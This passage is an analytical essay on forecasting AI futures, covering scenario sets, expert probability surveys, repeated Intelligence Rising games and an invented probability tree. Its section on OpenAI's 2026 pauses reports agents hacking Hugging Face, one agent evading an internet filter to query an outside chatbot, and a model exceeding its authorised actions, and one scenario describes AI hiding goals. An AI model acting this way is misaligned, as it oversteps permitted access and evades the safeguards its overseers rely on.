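Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI to change the world a great deal over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and people adopting those products and reorganising their work. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had changed the layout of their factories and trained workers for it.

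Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also deny that a more intelligent system must escape human control, and think that a growing share of human work will be directing and checking AI. Since nobody can forecast such a technology well, they recommend resilience, meaning measures that limit damage whatever its cause.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, mistakes happen in one hospital or one company, and others learn from them. A wrong turn in 2027 leaves time for another decision in 2029, so no committee ever has to decide everything in one meeting. They think single decisions matter little because people get so many chances to correct them. Kulveit and his co-authors also think single decisions matter little, but their reason is that the pressure continues whatever anyone decides.

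The disagreement with *AI 2027* is largely about what happens inside the leading AI companies. Hospitals and factories may take decades to change, but OpenBrain can use its coding agents to build better ones without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. The evidence on how much AI speeds up coding is mixed. Lifland and colleagues cite surveys in which Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at 4 times. METR measured only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. AI company staff probably overestimate the benefit. Even if coding speed really doubled, research as a whole would speed up by much less, because the company would still have to wait for computers to finish its experiments.

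In a late 2025 article for the magazine *Asterisk*, members of the two groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until much more general systems arrived, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived and spread soon. So the groups can agree about much of the present and still disagree about which juncture, if any, lies ahead.

### OpenAI pauses, restarts and pauses again

OpenAI faced real decisions of this kind in the summer of 2026. In July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. On 18 August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August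 and then restarted it. On 3 September it began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers.

The next juncture came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then said it would also pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

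Events in the story show that its alternatives were available. OpenAI had been training before each pause and resumed after the first, so it could have continued. Because the company had planned the October release, that is the best-supported alternative, much like the voyage Darwin's father first refused. It is harder to say what difference these choices made. The tests give reason to expect trouble from GPT-6.1 Astra but don't show what the trouble would have been, so nobody can yet say that shelving it prevented a disaster.

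Even the reasons for the pause are in doubt. The Press Trust of India traced it to the agent that evaded the filter, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. A historian would want the company's internal papers, like those de Cock had for the Berlin commission.

The episode looks less like a fork than the vote in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's committee chooses once between racing and slowing down, whereas OpenAI stopped some things, kept others going, restarted within weeks and stopped again, and each step changed what the next choice was about. On 29 September it also signed a voluntary agreement with the White House and five other companies on internal controls and outside auditors. On 28 August an employee could truthfully have described the restart as the end of the pause, but a month later it was the start of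 an interval between two pauses.

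## Sets of scenarios and games played many times

When OpenAI restarted its training run on 28 August 2026, nobody could have known whether the next month would bring a smooth release, another incident or another pause. A single story follows one path, and even *AI 2027*, with its two endings, leaves out most of the possible paths. Planners who want to show more of them write several short stories, or ask people to play out the same situation many times.

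### How planners build a set

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American research institute RAND, pioneered scenarios as a planning method in the 1960s, and Royal Dutch Shell made it famous. Before the 1973 oil crisis, Shell's planners, led by Pierre Wack, had worked out how the supply of oil could tighten. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) credits the method with helping Shell do much better than its competitors. But Shell may have done well for other reasons, and people rarely write about companies whose scenarios failed to help.

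The procedure usually starts from a decision, such as whether to build a refinery. The planners list whatever could affect it and separate what is already bound to happen from what is uncertain. Wack's example of the first kind was the flood that people downstream on the Ganges can expect within days of heavy rain on the upper river. The planners then pick the two uncertain items that matter most, imagine two extremes for each, and write a story for each of the four combinations. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026), for example, combines the pace of AI progress with how well prepared workers are for it. A manager may then prefer a plan that works tolerably in all four futures to a plan that works very well in only one.

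Planners choose scenarios that differ from one another, and these may not be the most likely ones. *The future of AI*, a European set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, ranges from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. It states that its starting points were chosen to be diverse and thought-provoking as well as plausible. The five stories are therefore not meant to be read as five equally likely futures.

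### Two official sets for 2030

The simplest official set of scenarios varies only AI progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes four paths, from a stall to an acceleration. These are easy to remember and compare, but they leave open what governments, companies and workers do along the way.

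British officials tried to include more of this. They wrote a first set in 2023, and replaced it in June 2026 with the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In 2023 the team chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 2⁵, or 32, combinations. They removed combinations that did not hold together, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the new edition the team rewrote all the stories and separated the effect of AI on jobs from how widely people use it. The six uncertainties are now:

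- how capable AI becomes;
- how many companies and countries have the best systems;
- how secure the systems are;
- how widely people adopt them;
- how many workers they displace;
- how far countries cooperate.

Progress slows in two of the five new scenarios. In "Slow Burn", AI causes less disruption than people expected. In "Open Frontier", many companies and countries have powerful systems, and criminals use them widely. Progress continues in "Augmented Growth", where people stay involved in most tasks, and in "Transformation Economy", where AI displaces many office workers and most of the profits go abroad. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and some systems hide goals of their own.

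A policymaker might compare the first two to learn what difference widely available AI makes. Both are at the bottom of the five-point scale for capability, but security scores 4 in Slow Burn and only 2 in Open Frontier. However, the scenarios also differ in other ways. In Slow Burn, progress slows because of limits on computing power, data and current AI designs, while in Open Frontier a geopolitical conflict has disrupted supplies. That conflict could make the world less secure however many companies had good systems. To isolate the effect of availability, someone would have to write a version of Slow Burn in which only availability changed, as Virmajoki recommends for studying the past.

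The writers also leave out some futures on purpose. They generally assume that more capable AI leads people to use it more, and they admit this could be wrong. The set therefore has no future in which AI is very capable but few organisations manage to use it, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to this for many years. Six scales with five marks each give 5⁶, or 15,625, possible profiles, so five stories are a small sample.

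The writers also give no probabilities, which would be hard to assign because they say the real future will contain elements of each scenario and may pass from one into another. If Slow Burn could turn into Take-Off in 2029, "the probability of Slow Burn" has no clear meaning. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can supply what Beatty calls the juncture by adding a policy and asking what it would change.

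The lowest point on a scale can change. In the 2026 edition, even the lowest capability level describes systems substantially better than those of 2026, so a reader who wants to know what would follow if progress stopped altogether needs another source.

### What experts think the chances are

The Forecasting Research Institute did ask for probabilities, and its *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and all read the same three descriptions of 2030.

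In the slow scenario, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises it, AI can review a body of research as well as a capable PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it completes programming tasks that take a person five days and runs laboratories with some human help. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms all humans at many tasks and can manage a business as well as a competent chief executive. Economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 per cent, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. AI experts gave the slow scenario 38 per cent, the public 41 per cent and superforecasters 45 per cent.

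These figures add up to 100 per cent because the Institute asked which scenario would match the world most closely, and only one can. This wording prevents the error that Tetlock's experts made, but it means that 14 per cent is only the probability that the rapid scenario will be the closest match. By the conjunction rule, the probability that everything in its description comes true must be lower, since a world in which AI ran most businesses but robots could barely walk might still match that scenario best.

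An earlier survey shows how easily the meaning of such a figure can change with its wording. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people repeatedly. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, gave the average expert's view as a 28 per cent chance of slow progress and a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. After a reader objected, the Institute reworded the result, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the new version. The average expert thought that 23 per cent *of the panel* would say in 2030 that the world looked most like the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain of moderate progress but expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario would have given the same answer.

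An average also hides how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An average of 14 per cent could come from every expert saying 14, or from a few saying 70 and most saying close to zero.

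The probabilities are probably already somewhat out of date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts who had rated AI's likely impact in 2025 rated it higher nine months later. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete programming tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

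### When the branch makes a difference

Once a set of scenarios has clear branches, forecasters can estimate outcomes for each. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The table gives the median expert's estimates, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

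| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Institute describes this as a fivefold increase in risk, which fits the last two rows. By 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, though from a very small base. Desjardins's comparison requires these two conditional probabilities, and here, unusually, both concern branches that are still open.

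A rough sum combines them with the scenario probabilities. Suppose the risk by 2050 in the moderate scenario, which the table does not cover, is between 1 and 5 per cent. With the economists' probabilities, the overall risk is then at least 0.39 × 1 + 0.47 × 1 + 0.14 × 5, or about 1.6 per cent, and at most about 3.4 per cent. This mixes two groups of people and treats median answers as if they came from one person, so only the size of the range is meaningful. Most of the range comes from the moderate scenario.

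Rapid progress may not cause the whole gap between the columns. It might be more likely in a world where companies already cut corners, and cutting corners would then cause some of the extra danger. But the forecasters' written reasons suggest that rapid progress does add danger, since both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

Some outcomes barely depend on which scenario occurs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, most groups expected average life satisfaction to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, whatever the pace of AI. Economic growth is an intermediate case. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year in 2050, and by 3.5 per cent in the rapid scenario. But the economists' 80 per cent confidence range for the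 rapid scenario ran from 1 to 7 per cent, so learning that progress had been rapid would leave most of their uncertainty about growth in place.

Other forecasting exercises have involved far fewer people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a workshop based on four scenarios for 2030 with about 20 experts and professional forecasters. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers warned readers not to treat the results as authoritative.

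Events can also come close to an outcome that forecasters were asked about without matching it. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Institute did not count this, because the models had already been released.

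### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Gould regretted that nobody could replay the tape of life, but people can replay a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024 and totalling nearly 200 hours. Four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. In each turn, which stands for two years, a team chooses two policy actions and which AI research to fund, without knowing what the others will do. Teams may keep actions secret. A facilitator then works out the results, rolling dice where chance plays a part. The most advanced AI in the game is "radically transformative", meaning it could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

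Three facilitators, who had helped design the game, listed what they remembered and sorted it into 12 recurring patterns. The table shows some of these patterns, each with a feature of the game that favours it.

| What recurred | How often | What in the game favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of AI models or research secrets | Among the most common events in all games | Teams collect "cyber power" and can act in secret |
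| Companies race when research is public | Almost always | Each team has its own conditions for winning |
| Governments respond late to new AI | Most games | The designers had companies create problems for governments to solve |
| Teams agree to slow down or develop AI jointly | Few games, usually with a defector | The facilitator may ask each team in secret whether it will comply |
| A team delays deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent danger | Never | Teams often reach it on the last turn |

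The facilitators give few counts. They rely mostly on memory, helped by notes on 17 of the 43 games. They also compared lessons as they went, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers.

The last row looks like the strongest result. In almost every game the facilitator explicitly offered the team the choice of waiting, and no team took it, so this seems not to be a juncture in Beatty's sense. But a team that waits on the final turn has no later turn in which to benefit, whereas a real company would still exist the next day. Earlier in the games, the same players sometimes paused development before reaching the most advanced systems. The facilitators say that this often prevented catastrophe, though they think it less realistic. On this evidence, the choice to wait matters when there is still time to benefit from it.

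Even without the problem of the last turn, an unbroken run of games would prove less than it seems to. If each team had a 7 per cent chance of waiting, the chance that none would wait in 40 independent games is 0.93⁴⁰, or about 5.5 per cent. That is unlikely, but not unlikely enough to rule out a 7 per cent chance of waiting. The actual games were also not independent, since the same three people ran them under much the same rules.

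### What the players brought with them

Repeating a game changes the dice rolls and often the players, but not what the players have in common. Twenty-one of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and most of the rest in Europe or online. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members worry about AI more than most people do. At least 39 included some players who worked on AI or its governance, or were training to.

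In the games, players acting as the Chinese government tended to take safety seriously and act consistently, and the facilitators became more willing to accept the idea of China "winning". But most of those players were Europeans and Americans, so the pattern is evidence of what well-informed Westerners think Chinese leaders are like. A session with retired Chinese officials might have gone quite differently. The facilitators doubt that players who portray an actor confidently portray it accurately. They noticed that even American citizens had trouble switching between playing presidents of different parties, which suggests that players' portrayals of foreign leaders deserve even less trust.

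When the bacteria that researchers froze and thawed evolved the same ability again, that was evidence about bacteria, but players in a game only stand in for real leaders. If 43 groups of players do the same thing, real leaders may be likely to do it too, or the players may just share a belief about leaders. More games with similar players can't show which explanation is right. Deliberately varying the players and the rules would help, as Desjardins and his colleagues suggest for laboratory experiments. The designers did change the rules in 2023, when they gave players a list of policies drawn from research on governing AI, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave those games out of the analysis. Including them might have shown whether governments in the games still react late when players have a list of policies to choose from.

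The games are still useful. A pattern that surprises the designers is harder to attribute to the rules. The designers had made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, to show players that it could, and were dismayed to find that events were closer to the game than to their own estimates. Players also discover junctures that a lone writer might miss, because an opponent is looking for them.

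### A story that a computer can tell again

A computer can run a model thousands of times without the fatigue or habits of human players, though its programmer's choices also shape the results. The historian of science Wise (2017), in *On the Narrative Form of Simulations*, likens what scientists learn from simulations to what readers learn from a historical narrative. A simulation generates events one after another from a model, and someone who watches a single run follows it much as Gallie's reader follows a story. Unlike the reader, she can change one thing and run it again, so she can see what the model produces on a path not taken, where a historian has to rely on judgement. Her findings are about the model, and they hold for the world only so far as the model represents it accurately.

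The smallest useful model of this kind is a tree with a probability on each branch. Suppose an AI laboratory has had a serious incident. **Every number in this example is invented.** The laboratory pauses with probability 0.4 and otherwise carries on. Outside audits follow with probability 0.5 after a pause and 0.2 without one. The risk of a serious accident is 0.05 with both a pause and audits, 0.10 with only one, and 0.20 with neither. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 runs.

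| Path | Runs | Risk of an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, then audits | 200 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Pause, no audits | 200 | 0.10 | 20 |
| No pause, then audits | 120 | 0.10 | 12 |
| No pause, no audits | 480 | 0.20 | 96 |
| All paths | 1,000 | 0.138 | 138 |

The total risk of an accident is 0.138. The risk is 0.075 after a pause (30 accidents in 400 runs) and 0.18 without one (108 in 600). The pause therefore lowers the risk by 0.105.

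Woodward's kind of intervention measures the effect of audits by fixing whether they happen, whatever the laboratory does. If audits always happened, the risk would be 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.08. If they never happened, it would be 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20, or 0.16. Audits therefore lower the risk by 0.08, which is less than the effect of the pause. Comparing the runs that had audits with those that did not gives a larger gap of about 0.10, since the risks are 22 in 320, or about 0.07, and 116 in 680, or about 0.17. Part of that gap is due to the pause, because audits are more common after a pause.

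It does not matter much more, and the order can change. Each row below alters one of the invented inputs and keeps the rest.

| Change | Total risk | Difference made by the pause | Difference made by audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.138 | 0.105 | 0.080 |
| The laboratory pauses with probability 0.8 | 0.096 | 0.105 | 0.060 |
| Public anger raises the chance of audits without a pause to 0.6 | 0.114 | 0.065 | 0.080 |
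| A pause without audits barely helps (risk 0.18) | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.112 |
| The risk with neither is 0.40 | 0.234 | 0.265 | 0.200 |

In the third row the pause loses its lead because carrying on provokes the same audits that a pause would have. In the fourth, a pause is useful mainly because it makes audits more likely. Two people could agree on the shape of this tree and still disagree about which juncture decides the outcome. Someone who thinks that laboratories waste their pauses should focus on the audits, while someone who thinks that a pause gives engineers time to fix the fault should focus on the pause.

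The path with neither a pause nor audits contributes 96 of the 138 accidents, so its risk estimate has the most influence on the total. Raising that estimate by five percentage points adds 0.024 to the total risk, while the same increase on the path with both safeguards adds 0.010. A researcher with time to check only one of the four risk estimates should check the one for the path with neither safeguard.

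A single history would show very little of this. In 492 of the 600 runs where the laboratory carries on, there is no accident, and a commentator could say that the critics had been wrong to want a pause. In 30 of the 138 runs that end in an accident, the laboratory had paused, and a commentator could say that pausing had been pointless. Even 43 runs would be a poor guide. The laboratory would pause in about 17 of them, with one or so ending in an accident, and carry on in about 26, with four or five ending in an accident, so a little luck could make the two choices look equally risky.
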